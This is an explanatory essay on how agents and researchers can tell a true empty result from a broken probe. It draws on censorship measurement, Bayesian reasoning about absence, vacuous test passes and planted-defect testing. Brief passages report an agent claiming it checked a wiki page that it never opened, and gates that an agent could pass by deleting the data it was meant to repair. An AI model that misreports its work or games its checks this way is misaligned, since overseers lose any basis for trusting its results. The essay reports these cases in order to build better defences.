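Running controls usually costs little money. Li and colleagues' entire study used hundreds of live calls and twelve language models, and it cost less than eight dollars. Agents also often send identical queries. The 815 tool calls in that study included only 44 distinct requests, so a harness could store a control's result briefly and reuse it. In Dip and colleagues' simulated catalogue, testing the count identity on every condition took an average of 5.2 extra queries per call. When there was a fault, checking the conditions in random order and stopping at the first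 failure cut this average to 2.3 and caught just as many faults.

Rate limits may matter more than money. Segura and colleagues generated 469,029 tests to get the 4,720 they used, because most of their random search words returned nothing or too many results. Their Spotify searches worked better after they took search words from real album titles. An agent can likewise save calls by picking its controls from records it has already seen.

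Controls can also burden the servers they query. Chrome's random names have no valid ending, so the lookups go to the root servers at the top of the DNS. Verisign's *Chromium's impact on root DNS traffic* estimated that these lookups made up about half of all queries to the root servers, or some 60 billion on a typical day. APNIC (2021) reports that the developers later turned the test off on Android and added a setting to disable it. A few extra queries from one agent are harmless, but a popular harness that attached a control to every lookup could cause a similar problem, so it makes sense to run controls only on results that will support a conclusion.

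### A procedure for an agent

1. Send the real query and keep a copy of the exact request. Check the filter names against the API's published list, if there is one, and make sure that the response has arrived whole.
2. If the result is empty, find a record that should meet the same filters, using a different route. Write down its ID, then search for it with the filters copied from the real query.
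3. If that record does not appear, remove the filters one at a time. When it appears, the filter removed last is probably at fault. Correct that filter and repeat both the real query and the control.
4. If the result is a count, change the value of each filter in turn and check that the count changes. If the API supports "not", test the count identity for each condition as well.
5. If the result is that a single item exists, look up a random name of the same form in the same place. If the result is that it does not exist, look up an item that does.
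6. Repeat any control that fails, after a pause. If the data are live, repeat the real query too and allow for the difference.
7. Report the result together with the query, the source and the controls. If a control still fails, report that the search did not work, and do not report a zero or a count.

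## How do internet measurement projects tell blocking from a broken probe?

Researchers who measure internet censorship face much the same problem as a fact-checking agent. They test whether people in a given country can reach a website, but a page may fail to load because someone is blocking the site, the site is down, or the test machine is faulty. *ICLab* (Niaki, Cho and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes overt censorship, in which the user sees a *block page* saying that the site is forbidden, from covert censorship, in which the censor causes a network error that could have had another cause. Yemen has used block pages for pornography, which is illegal there, and network errors for political content that is legal but disfavoured. A covert block looks like a fault, so researchers need controls to tell the two apart.

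### Quack's sequence of requests

*Quack* (VanderSloot, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) tests for censorship in a country from outside it. Its vantage points (the places a measurement is made from) are echo servers, which return whatever text they receive. The researchers send an echo server text that looks like a request for a page on a sensitive website. If nothing interferes, the server returns exactly the same text. Censorship equipment that scans traffic for forbidden names may instead cut the connection or insert its own message.

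Lost data or a failing server can also produce a wrong response. Censored Planet ran Quack from 2018 to 2021, and its documentation, *HTTP(S) Data*, describes four steps for ruling out these causes.

1. Send a request that names a harmless website. If the response is wrong, stop and remove the server from the list.
2. Send the sensitive request. If the response is wrong, repeat it up to four more times.
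3. If all five attempts fail, send a harmless request again.
4. If that fails too, wait and send it once more.

| First harmless request | Sensitive requests | Second harmless request | Harmless request after a delay | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not sent | Not sent | Not sent | The server is broken |
| Succeeds | One succeeds | Not sent | Not sent | No sign of blocking |
| Succeeds | All five fail | Succeeds | Not sent | Possible blocking of the sensitive name |
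| Succeeds | All five fail | Fails | Succeeds | Possible blocking, which also cut off harmless traffic for a while |
| Succeeds | All five fail | Fails | Fails | The server is broken, so there is no result |

The harmless request is a positive control for the connection, because the response must arrive, and a negative control for censorship, because the test must not report any.

The delay is needed because some censors react to a forbidden name by blocking all traffic between the two machines for a time, so a harmless control request sent immediately afterwards would fail too. When VanderSloot and colleagues triggered such blocks on purpose, about half the servers responded correctly again within 60 seconds and 99.9% within 100 seconds, so they wait two minutes before sending the control request.

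The number of retries is a compromise. With a single attempt, every lost packet would look like censorship. But more attempts make Quack more likely to miss real censorship, because censorship equipment sometimes lets a forbidden request through, for instance when overloaded, and Quack records "not blocked" after one success. If a censor missed one request in ten at random, Quack would miss the blocking about 41% of the time with five attempts. VanderSloot and colleagues accept this because they would rather miss some blocking than report blocking that isn't there.

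The 2018 paper's test sends no harmless request before the sensitive one, although the researchers did scan for working echo servers every day. Even with harmless requests before and after the sensitive one, a server will look censored if it fails after the first harmless request and recovers before the second. VanderSloot and colleagues therefore do not treat a single failed test as censorship. They compare results across all the servers in a country and require at least 15 servers per country.

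They also measured how often the method raises a false alarm, by sending 1,109 harmless names to about 54,500 servers. The median failure rate per name was below 0.01%, and the highest was 0.08%. On a list of sensitive websites, the highest rate was 8.5%.

### Templates and failed controls

Hyperquack extends the method to ordinary web servers. These do not echo requests, so the researchers first learn what each server normally returns by asking it for several made-up domains that it does not host. If the responses agree, they remove changeable parts such as cookies and save the rest as the server's template, which is often an error page. They then ask the same server for a sensitive domain that it does not host either. A response that matches the template means nothing interfered, while a block page, a timeout or a cut connection does not match.

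Censored Planet marks a row "controls_failed" when every control request to a server fails to match its template. It tells users to leave these rows out of any analysis because the fault probably lies in the server or the network. An excluded row counts neither as blocking nor as evidence that the site was reachable.

The internet shutdown in Belarus in August 2020 shows why this rule matters. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) reports that failed connections in tests of sensitive sites rose about a hundredfold on the first day. Without controls, this would have looked like a sudden campaign against individual websites. But failed controls rose about tenfold on the same day, which pointed to a wider failure. Discarding the failed rows also removes evidence of the shutdown, which is itself a severe restriction. Researchers can keep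 that evidence by counting failed controls separately.

A template can also mislead when the server and the sensitive website both belong to Akamai's network. The server then responds to the request with a redirect or a timeout instead of its usual error page. The made-up domains are not Akamai customers, so they do not trigger this behaviour, and the control differs from the test in more than being harmless. In a 2023 analysis, Sundara Raman and colleagues reclassified almost 62 million such results from nine months of 2022 as normal, about 3.3% of the total. Researchers had often counted such results as censorship in earlier studies.

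### Controls in another location

OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, tests for blocking from inside a country through volunteers who run its app. The app looks up a website's address, connects to it and downloads the page. A control server on an uncensored network does the same, and OONI compares the results. If the volunteer's connection fails and the control server's succeeds, the site may be blocked. If both get a page, OONI checks whether the status codes differ, or whether the length, header names and title all differ.

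OONI previously ran its controls over Tor, a network that hides users' locations by relaying their traffic through volunteers' machines. A website sees only the address of the last machine, the exit node. Cloudflare and others treated exit nodes differently from ordinary visitors, so the control could be refused while the OONI user received the real page. The comparison then suggested censorship where there was none. OONI moved to a control server because websites were less likely to discriminate against it, but this only reduces the bias. A biased control can also hide real blocking, because a site that refuses the control server may seem to be down for everyone.

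Controls can also fail outright. Niaki and colleagues' ICLab platform tests websites mostly through commercial VPN servers, which relay traffic through other countries. It repeated every test from a control machine on a US university network, but that machine had outages. The researchers filled the gaps with other groups' public data, then added three more control machines in Europe, Asia and the United States.

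They also had to decide what to conclude when a control failed. If the test machine and the control machine get the same explicit refusal to connect, ICLab records the site as down for everyone. If only the test machine is refused, it records "probable censorship". If the errors differ, or the control gets no response at all, it records "uncertain" and does not count the case as censorship. Niaki and colleagues confidently attributed 143,225 instances of injected traffic to censorship, but they could classify more than 15 million connection errors only as "probable".

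### A server with a fixed response

Comparing results from two locations works poorly when a website gives different visitors different pages. *Understanding the Practices of Global Censorship through Accurate, End-to-End Measurements* (Jin, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called Disguiser that avoids this comparison. A test machine sends the researchers' own server a request that names a sensitive website, and the server returns the same fixed content whatever the request names. A censor that looks for the name will still react, so if the fixed content does not arrive, something on the way has interfered.

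Disguiser uses two further controls to detect faults in the route. If a request times out, it requests an uncensored domain before trying again, to confirm that the test machine is still online. It also tests for caches, which store copies of pages and may return one without contacting the server. The test machine fetches a page from a reference server, then requests the same address from the Disguiser server, which has different content. If the machine receives the reference page again, a cache has supplied it, and the researchers exclude that machine.

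Disguiser detected 292,852 cases of censorship in 58 million measurements. A manual review of suspicious responses, such as unexpected pages, found 58 false positives. The true number of false positives may be higher, because more than half the detections were timeouts or cut connections, which leave no page to inspect, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify a false positive caused by repeated packet loss.

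The claim that Disguiser has no false negatives holds only for the requests it sends. It records "not censored" only when the fixed content arrives, but it never contacts the real website, so it cannot detect a censor that blocks the site's network address instead of its name. Quack has a similar limitation. It sends requests to the port for echo servers, not to the ports that web traffic uses, and Jin and colleagues found censors in 32 countries that ignored requests on non-standard ports. Against those censors, Quack's controls would pass even though its test could not trigger blocking.

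### Trusted resolvers and control domains

A censor can also tamper with the DNS, so that a website's name leads to the wrong address. The usual control is to send the same query to a trusted resolver, a DNS server run by a company such as Google or Cloudflare, and compare the addresses. But large websites have servers in many places and direct visitors to different ones, so the addresses can differ without any tampering. *CERTainty* (Tsai, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that 72.45% of the cases this kind of comparison flagged as manipulation were false positives. The comparison also missed 9.70% of the cases the paper's own method identified.

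Their method connects to the address and checks its TLS certificate, which browsers use to confirm that a server is authorized to represent a domain. A censor normally cannot get a valid certificate for somebody else's domain, so the check works even when the address differs from the one the trusted resolver gave. The 72.45% figure is measured against this method's results, so it depends on how well certificates and known block pages identify tampering.

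In *ProtoScan*, Wampler, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) send requests for sensitive domains to network addresses that nobody seems to be using, so any response probably comes from a censor. They also send requests for ten control domains that no known censor blocks, some of them unregistered. If an address responds to one of these, a real machine or a firewall is probably there, so they exclude the address.

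This control cannot detect a scanner that has stopped receiving responses. Such a scanner passes its negative controls, and its empty results for sensitive names look like an absence of censorship. During early scans, most of China blocked one of the researchers' own addresses, and the number of responses fell sharply. The researchers noticed the drop and switched to another address. A positive control, such as a name that China is known to censor, would have exposed the fault directly.

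### What the false-positive figures count

The published error rates look contradictory, partly because they have different denominators.

| System | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quack | Failures per harmless name | Median below 0.01%, highest 0.08% |
| Censored Planet, 2018–2020 | "Blocked" results later removed as false | About 500 million of 1.5 billion |
| ICLab | False-positive rate of its DNS test | About 1 in 10,000 |
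| Comparison with trusted resolvers | Share of detections that were false | 72.45% |
| Disguiser | Known false positives among all measurements | 58 in 58 million |

Blocking is rare, so a test that seldom errs can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose censors block one site in 1,000, and a test catches every blocked site but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. About half its detections would be false. Disguiser's 58 errors amount to one in a million measurements, but about one in 5,000 detections. The second figure is more useful to someone who has received a "blocked" result.

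The Censored Planet figures come from *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020). About a third of the results marked as blocked, or 500 million, were false positives, even though the platform ran controls. The researchers found them by grouping similar pages and labelling each group by hand. One cause was Cloudflare's bot checks, which may challenge the test request but not the control. *Censored Planet* does not say how many of the false positives were bot checks. Some of the remaining billion results may also be false positives, because the researchers accepted every timeout and cut connection as real blocking on the grounds that the controls had passed. The later work on Akamai showed that this was unsafe.

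Measurements can turn up far more refusals from websites themselves than block pages from censors. In the nine months of 2022 data, 16.6 million responses matched known pages unrelated to censorship, such as bot checks and country restrictions, while 743,396 matched known block pages.

### Anomalies and confirmed blocks

Most projects now separate unexpected results from confirmed blocking. OONI's documentation lists four labels. "OK" means the site loaded as expected, and "failed" means the test did not work properly. "Anomaly" means the result shows signs of interference. "Confirmed blocked" requires a fingerprint, which is either a known block page or a network address associated with censorship. OONI advises researchers to study failed tests too, because censorship can make a test fail.

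OONI labels most real blocking "anomaly", because a cut connection doesn't show what cut it. It therefore recommends comparing many measurements. If a site fails in the same way every time on one network, blocking is likely, but a single failure among many successes is probably a false positive.

Even a confirmed block can be attributed to the wrong country. One OONI measurement from Australia correctly recorded a block page for the BBC, but the block came from Russia because the volunteer's device was using a Russian DNS resolver.

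Labels can mislead readers as well. Censored Planet removed its "anomaly" field because people took it to mean censorship. AI Analytics' *From Anomaly to Verified Incident* lists three levels for Voidly, a newer censorship dataset: "anomaly", "corroborated" and "verified incident". Choosing a threshold is also difficult. According to Voidly (2026), counting only OONI's confirmed blocks under-reports China, which often cuts connections without showing a block page, but counting anomalies adds many more false positives.

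Faulty or unofficial test software can also cause errors. *Faulty Measurement Detection and Anonymous Credentials at OONI* (2026) describes an unofficial program that submitted about 200 measurements a minute, all labelled as coming from China. Comparing each result with a control does not reveal such submissions, so OONI also looks for implausible submission rates and timestamps.

### What an agent with one connection can use

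An agent that cannot load a page can use Quack's sequence. It first fetches a page on the same site that is known to load, then tries the target several times with pauses, and then fetches the known page again. If the known page loads both times and the target never does, the problem is specific to the target, but this doesn't show whether the page is gone or the server is blocking the request. If the known page loads at first, fails just after the attempts and loads again a few minutes later, the site was probably throttling the agent.

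If the known page fails throughout, the agent should try an unrelated site. If that loads, the agent's connection works in general, but the first site could still be either down or blocking the agent. To tell which, the agent needs to test from a second location. It can use a remote fetching service, though OONI's experience with Tor suggests that websites may treat the service differently. ICLab's rule for a site that is "down for everyone" is also riskier here, because if the agent and the service both run in data centres, a site that blocks traffic from data centres may refuse both.

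An agent should not assume that its own failure to load a page reflects what other people see. OONI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* advises volunteers not to run its tests through a VPN, because the results would describe the VPN provider's network instead of their own. Similarly, an agent in a data centre can report that a page failed to load there, but it can't conclude from this that readers in another country can't load the page.

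An agent can use certificate checks, since they need only one connection. A valid certificate makes it unlikely that a censor forged the response, but the genuine server can still send a bot challenge or the wrong page. Whoever builds the harness can also use the agent's usual tools to fetch a page with known text from a fixed-response server, and see whether the tools shorten the page, alter it or return an old copy. This tests the tools and the connection, but not how other websites treat the agent.

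The large projects can also discard one odd server because they have dozens more in the same country, and they can wait weeks to see whether a failure recurs. A single agent that has to answer within minutes can do neither, so it should usually report a failed fetch as an anomaly, along with the error and the results of its controls. It can report a confirmed refusal when the response contains an explicit one, such as a country-restriction notice.

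## How much does an empty result prove after the controls pass?

A zero is stronger evidence of absence once the controls have passed, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the item exists. Let w be the probability that the probe works, and s the probability that a working probe finds an item that exists. The search finds an existing item with probability ws, so it misses one with probability 1 − ws. If the item does not exist, assume that the search is certain to return zero. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

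P(the item exists, given a zero) = p(1 − ws) / (p(1 − ws) + 1 − p).

Suppose p = 0.5, w = 0.8 and s = 0.95, and imagine 1,000 such searches. In 500 of them the item exists. The probe works in 400 of those 500 and finds the item in 380, which leaves 120 false zeros. The other 500 searches are for items that do not exist, and all of them return zero. The item therefore exists in 120 of the 620 searches that return zero, or about 19%. Broken probes account for 100 of the 120 false zeros.

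The assumption that an absent item always gives a zero fails if, for example, a server ignores a filter and returns unrelated records. *Invasive species eradication*, which discusses how to decide that a pest has gone from a region, accounts for such false detections with specificity, the probability of detecting nothing when the species is absent. If specificity is 90% and the other numbers stay the same, the 19% becomes 21%.

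Ecologists use the same reasoning when a search for a species finds nothing. Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020), in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, looked for a fungus that kills salamanders. They point out that the chance of missing a species that is present differs from the chance that it is present after a search has missed it. They assumed that the fungus infects 10% of the animals at an affected site and that a swab test detects 75% of infections. The chance that 30 animals all test negative at an affected site is then (1 − 0.1 × 0.75)³⁰, or about 10%. But the chance that the site is affected after 30 negative tests depends on the prior, which makes it about 9% if the prior was 50% and 46% if the prior was 90%.

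### What a passed control changes

A passed control raises w, the probability that the probe works. Assume that a working probe always passes the control, and let q be the probability that a broken probe passes it too. After a pass, the new value is

w′ = w / (w + (1 − w)q).

Suppose 80% of probes work (w = 0.8) and 5% of broken probes still pass the controls (q = 0.05). Out of 1,000 probes, 800 work and pass, and 10 of the 200 broken ones also pass. A probe that passes therefore has an 800 in 810 chance of working, or 98.8%. Passing the controls lowers the chance that the item exists despite an empty result from 19% to about 6%.

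If q = 1, every broken probe passes the control, so w stays at 0.8 and the chance stays at 19%. The control in the chat workspace had this flaw because it left out the malformed filter.

| Prior probability that the item exists | After a zero with no control, or with a control for which q = 1 | After a zero and a passed control with q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 19% | 6% |
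| 90% | 68% | 36% |

With a prior of 50%, a second independent control with the same q lowers the chance that the item exists despite the empty result only from 5.8% to 4.8%. More such controls can't lower it much further, because even a working probe misses one item in 20.

An agent will rarely know these numbers. It could estimate w from how often its earlier queries to the same service failed their controls, but p and s are usually judgements. The calculation is most useful for seeing which of them matters. If s is only 0.6, as it might be for a keyword search of informal messages, a passed control lowers the chance only from 34% to 29%, so the agent would do better to try other search terms than to run another control.

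### Silence from a broken beacon

The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, depended on a similar calculation. Each of the plane's two recorders carried a beacon that was supposed to emit a sound under water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, put the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 80%, and the chance that the sensors would detect a working beacon within range at 90%. For a single beacon, ws is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

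The second beacon raises the detection probability to 0.92 if the two fail independently. If any crash that destroys one also destroys the other, the probability stays at 0.72. Stone and colleagues considered shared failure more likely and settled on 0.77. An agent that repeats a search faces the same problem. Sending the query again, or trying a second service that copies the first one's database, adds little evidence when both attempts would fail for the same reason.

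The wreck lay inside the area where ships had listened for its beacons. When investigators recovered one of the beacons, it gave no signal even with a charged battery. The later sonar searches had a positive control of sorts, because the sonar picked up oil drums on the sea floor. The beacon search had no equivalent, because nobody could check whether the beacons were sounding. Because of doubts about the beacons, Stone and colleagues drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas, and searchers found it in April 2011 after a week of looking.

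Stone (2014) says in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of the wreck's location together, because the silence was evidence about both. A zero is likewise evidence about both the probe and the target. In the 1,000 searches above, 200 of the 620 zeros come from broken probes, so a zero alone raises the probability that the probe is broken from 20% to 32%. If the prior probability that the target exists is 90%, a zero raises it to 63%. An agent that gets a zero for something it strongly expected to find should therefore suspect the probe first.

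### How many controls bound a miss rate?

One passed control is good evidence that a probe can work, but weak evidence that it finds every record it should. If a probe misses a fraction m of those records, it passes n controls with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

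This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who had seen no complications in more than 30 operations. By this rule, an agent needs about 60 passed controls to show that a search misses at most 5% of records, and about 300 to show that it misses at most 1%. For small n, the exact equation is better. It gives an upper limit on the miss rate of 26% after ten passes and 95% after one.

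*Detectability and impact of repetitive surveys on threatened West African crocodylians* uses the same equation to calculate how many times surveyors need to visit a site before they can infer that a crocodile species is absent. If a single visit would detect the species 30% of the time when it is present, nine visits without a sighting are enough for 95% confidence.

The rule assumes that the controls are independent and that the probe is as likely to miss a real target as it is to miss a control, but either assumption may be wrong. GitHub's code search does not cover files of 384 KB or more, so 300 controls in small files could all pass while the search missed every large one. An agent can make the problem worse by picking controls from its own earlier search results, because those are all records that the search can find. A fairer sample would come from another route, such as a random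 selection of records from a full export, and would include the kinds of record that the question is about.

### Bounded absence

Even when the controls pass, an empty result applies only to what the search covered. It can support a claim of *bounded absence*, which means that something is missing from a named source over a stated range. To make such a claim, an agent should name the source, the account it used, the range of dates or files, and the exact terms and filters. It should also confirm that it received the complete output. Someone else can then check a claim such as "This channel contains no message with the word 'launch' between 3 and 10 March."

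Default settings can make a search narrower than it sounds. Pant gives the example of ripgrep, a program that searches text files. By default, it skips hidden files, binary files and files covered by the project's ignore rules, so an agent that reports "I searched the directory" may have missed the file that matters.

An empty result also applies only to the time of the check. The listing of published posts showed only that Pant's two drafts were not on the sites that day. Concluding that they were "never published" would have gone beyond the evidence and may well have been false, because one of the drafts describes its own earlier accidental release.

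*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) formally states that a "no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the whole scope of the question. If the question is whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title, a complete index of the conference's titles can support a "no". The top 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of the main track alone can't, even if all three sources show the same titles.

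Min and colleagues tested three language models on 2,500 pairs of examples with the same question and visible facts but different coverage. With a plain prompt, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly concluded that the item was absent in 37.2% of the cases with inadequate coverage, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. The hardest cases were those where only the type of source implied that a list was partial. Even with the rule written out in the prompt, the models recognised at most 28% of these. This matters for agents because search results seldom list what they omit.

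Prompts that made a model more cautious also made it withhold more justified denials. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its false denials from 26.9% to 13.0%, but raised the share of denials it withheld despite sufficient evidence from 13.2% to 30.6%. None of the three models tested is a frontier model, so stronger ones may judge coverage better.

A reader needs a record of the search because a fluent answer can hide places the agent failed to check. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) asked an agent whether anyone had created a certain wiki page in a simulated company. The agent answered that the page did not exist, without opening it. Two other models, which saw only the question and the answer, scored that answer 0.9 and 0.85 out of 1. One of them praised the agent for checking all the wiki activity that day, but the log of tool calls showed that it had not. The right places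 to look are known in advance in a simulation, but in real work someone has to decide what they are.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software label every lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale. Whether an empty lookup counts as proof of absence then depends on the source's coverage. The labels would keep an agent from mistaking a timeout for an empty result, but a silent failure would still be labelled empty. The software would therefore also need to record the controls.

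### Faults that passed controls miss

Some faults do not affect the control, or affect it but leave its result looking right. The table lists the main ones, with a check that can reveal each.

| Fault | Why the control can pass | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The record uses other words, such as "kickoff" for "launch" | The control searches for a word that its own record contains | Other search terms, or reading every record in the range |
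| The index leaves out some records, such as replies in threads | The control is an ordinary message | A control of the same kind as the target, or the original source |
| The server matches too broadly, but consistently | The counts still add up | A negative control with a nearly matching value |
| The agent never sent one of the filters | The control copies the incomplete query | Comparing the query with the question |
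| Semantic downgrade, as when the agent asks for "used" cars instead of certified pre-owned ones | The weaker filter works | Comparing the query with the question |
| The target has a blank field | The control's record has the field filled in | A separate search for records with that field blank |
| The server treats the control differently | It returns a stored copy, for instance, while the live search is down | Several new controls that closely resemble the target |

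Broad matching can leave the count identity true because it moves records from one part of the total to the other. Suppose that 120 tumour samples include 90 labelled "pass" and 12 labelled "pass-provisional", and the server counts any label that begins with "pass". It returns 102 samples that passed and 18 that did not, which still add up to 120. Searching for a sample known to be "pass-provisional" with the filter set to "pass" would expose the fault, because the server would return the sample when it should return nothing. Dip and colleagues found that checking the identity did not detect a similar fault, in which the server matched word stems, in any of 36 simulated tasks.

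They also describe a "consistent lie", in which an API gives false answers that agree with one another. They model it on a hostile API, but an ordinary permission rule can have a similar effect. If the rule hides the same records from every query, the counts are all consistent, and a control based on a visible record passes.

Dip and colleagues note that an agent can test whether each returned record meets the filter, but that this test cannot reveal a record the API never returned.

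Blank fields can make the count identity fail when the count is right, and they can also hide a fault. If a server counts samples with no quality result as "not passed", the "passed" and "not passed" counts add up to the total even though some samples were never tested.

### When a working probe fails its control

A working probe can also fail its control, for example because someone has deleted the record that the control is supposed to find. The agent may then discard a correct empty result or try to fix a filter that was already right.

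The same method gives the chance that a probe works even though it failed a control that is too strict. In Li and colleagues' tests, 5 of 47 repeated calls gave a different response the second time. A control that required identical responses would therefore fail on a working probe about 11% of the time. If 80% of probes work and a broken one fails the control 95% of the time, a probe that fails once still has a 31% chance of working. A second, independent failure lowers this to about 5%.

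## How can a check pass without testing anything?

Suppose an agent has to confirm that every link in a document works. It runs a script that extracts the links into a list, fetches each one and reports a failure if any are dead. If the extraction goes wrong and the list is empty, the script fetches nothing, finds no dead links and passes. This is a *vacuous pass*, in which a check succeeds because the thing it should have tested was absent or never examined.

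Software tests often have the same fault. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that looks for tests whose assertions (the lines that compare a result with the expected one) never run. The tool found 427 faulty tests in Java projects. One, in Alibaba's Sentinel, makes its assertions inside a loop over a list that is always empty. Another, in Apache Flink, makes them only under a condition that is always false, so both tests always pass.

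The fault is harder to spot when the assertion is outside the loop. A test may collect any bad items into a list and then assert that the list is empty. That assertion always runs, but it also passes when there were no items to check. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, scanned 2,811 test functions in their own software for vacuous tests and found 14. Their first scanner missed this form because it recognised only assertions inside a loop. Three of the 14 were security tests, including one that checked that no tool accepts a file path. It still passed after the researchers stopped the software from registering any tools.

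### Vacuous truth and model checking

The link script's logic is correct. "Every link in the list works" means the same as "the list contains no link that fails", which is true of an empty list. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. "Every link in the list is dead" is also true of an empty list, so the agent can test for this problem by running the check again with the condition reversed. If both versions pass, the check examined no links, because any link would fail one of them.

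Engineers who design computer chips use a similar test in model checking, where a program works out whether a property holds in every state that a design can reach. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, give the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In the notation of temporal logic this is

AG(request → AF grant),

where AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens next". The property holds in a system that never receives a request, even if the part that issues grants is broken.

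To detect this, the model checker replaces part of the formula with true or false and checks again.

| Property | System that never receives a request | System that grants every request it receives | System that ignores some requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request is eventually granted | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The same, with "granted" replaced by true | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The same, with "granted" replaced by false | Holds | Fails | Fails |

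Replacing "granted" with false makes the property require every request to lead to something impossible, so it can hold only if there are no requests. If replacing "granted" with true gives the same verdict, the grants made no difference and the original pass was vacuous. *LASA* (2025) describes this test for security properties that a language model has written for a chip design. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe the method more generally as a search for properties that could be made stricter and still hold for the system.

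When the version with false fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that contains a request. The original property holds, so the system must eventually grant that request. Such a run is called an *interesting witness*, because the property holds in it through a granted request and not through a lack of requests. Much like a positive control, it proves that the property applied to something. An agent that checks links can also supply a witness by reporting one of the links it fetched together with the response.

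The replacement test is reliable only when the replaced part occurs once in the formula. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) discusses the property (AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p), which means that either all possible next states have p or none do. Replacing p with true makes the first half always hold, and replacing it with false makes the second half always hold. The test would therefore call the property vacuous in every system, even though the property rules out a system that could move to either kind of state. Much of the later research on vacuity tries to handle such cases.

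In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory observed that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added, in remarks quoted by Gurfinkel and Chechik, that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the description of its environment. The 20% figure reflects only one laboratory's experience with first drafts, and "always" is probably too strong. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites other studies reporting that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For instance, a property about an optional feature may pass vacuously because this version of the chip has the feature switched off.

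Mathematical proofs can be vacuous too. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and a proof checker will accept the proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests proofs that AI agents write in a formal language by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary statement and checking whether the proof still passes. If it does, the proof did not depend on what the theorem claims. A theorem from a standard reference work on mathematical functions prompted this test. Its formal version looked faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its assumptions could not both be true.

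### Gates that accept a deleted file

Some harnesses use a *gate*, a check that determines whether an agent has finished its task. The gate checks the result of each attempt, and the agent keeps trying until the gate passes or no attempts remain. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a catalogue of 69 tasks with gates, in fields such as law, finance and software.

One task asked the agent to repair a set of accounts. Its gate tested whether debits equalled credits and whether every transaction had a category. An empty file meets both conditions because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no transactions to categorize, so an agent could pass by deleting the accounts. The instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate did not test for it. Benchmarks can reward an agent that does nothing for the same reason.

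Another gate is closer to fact-checking, because it was there to catch invented legal citations. It worked in four steps.

1. Read a reference file of known law reporters, the published series in which court decisions appear.
2. Build a search pattern from their abbreviations.
3. Search the document for citations that match the pattern.
4. Look up each match in the reference file.

The researchers gave the gate an invented case, "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100". The reference file did not list the reporter "F.3d", so the pattern did not match the citation. The gate passed the document because it found no citations, and therefore no invalid ones.

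Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that this gate is weakest on invented citations, where checking matters most, because such citations are more likely to name a reporter that the file lacks. Their example is "F.3d", the third series of the Federal Reporter, which is a very common source of US appeals court decisions. This suggests a wider problem, since the gate would have skipped every citation to that series, genuine or invented.

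A rule can also pass everything because the software never evaluates it. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model turned written company policies into rules that block forbidden tool calls. When the researchers switched off the system's own checks on these rules, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a retailer could not work. Each of these 11 rules either would block the agent permanently or would never run, because it read an argument that the tool does not accept. One blocked every conversation with the retailer's agent, but that kind of failure is easier to notice than a rule that never runs.

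### Planting a defect

The most direct way to find out whether a check can fail is to give it something it should reject. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) states that "nothing bad was found" is meaningful only if somebody has separately established that the detector can fire. *Mutation testing*, which dates from 1978, tests a check by planting a defect and requiring the check to fail. The planted defect is a positive control because it is known to exist and a working check must find it. To test the link script, an agent can add a dead link to a copy of the document. Adding it directly to the list of extracted links would bypass the extraction, which is the step that failed.

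Bhardwaj and colleagues planted defects in finished work that their gates had already accepted. A program emptied a file, filled it with spaces or replaced its contents with filler text. They kept this program from reading the gates' code, because the author of a gate tends to test it with mistakes they already had in mind. They also showed AI agents the purpose of a task but not its gate, and had them write 38 subtler defects. Some agents split a password in two to get it past a search for passwords, or deleted a faulty item instead of repairing it.

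The researchers report 47 defects in gates that had passed review and were already in use. The paper's summary gives the figure as 47 gates, but the detailed count is of defects, and one gate can have several.

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted defective work | 20 |
| The gate still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate rejected sound work | 2 |
| The gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |

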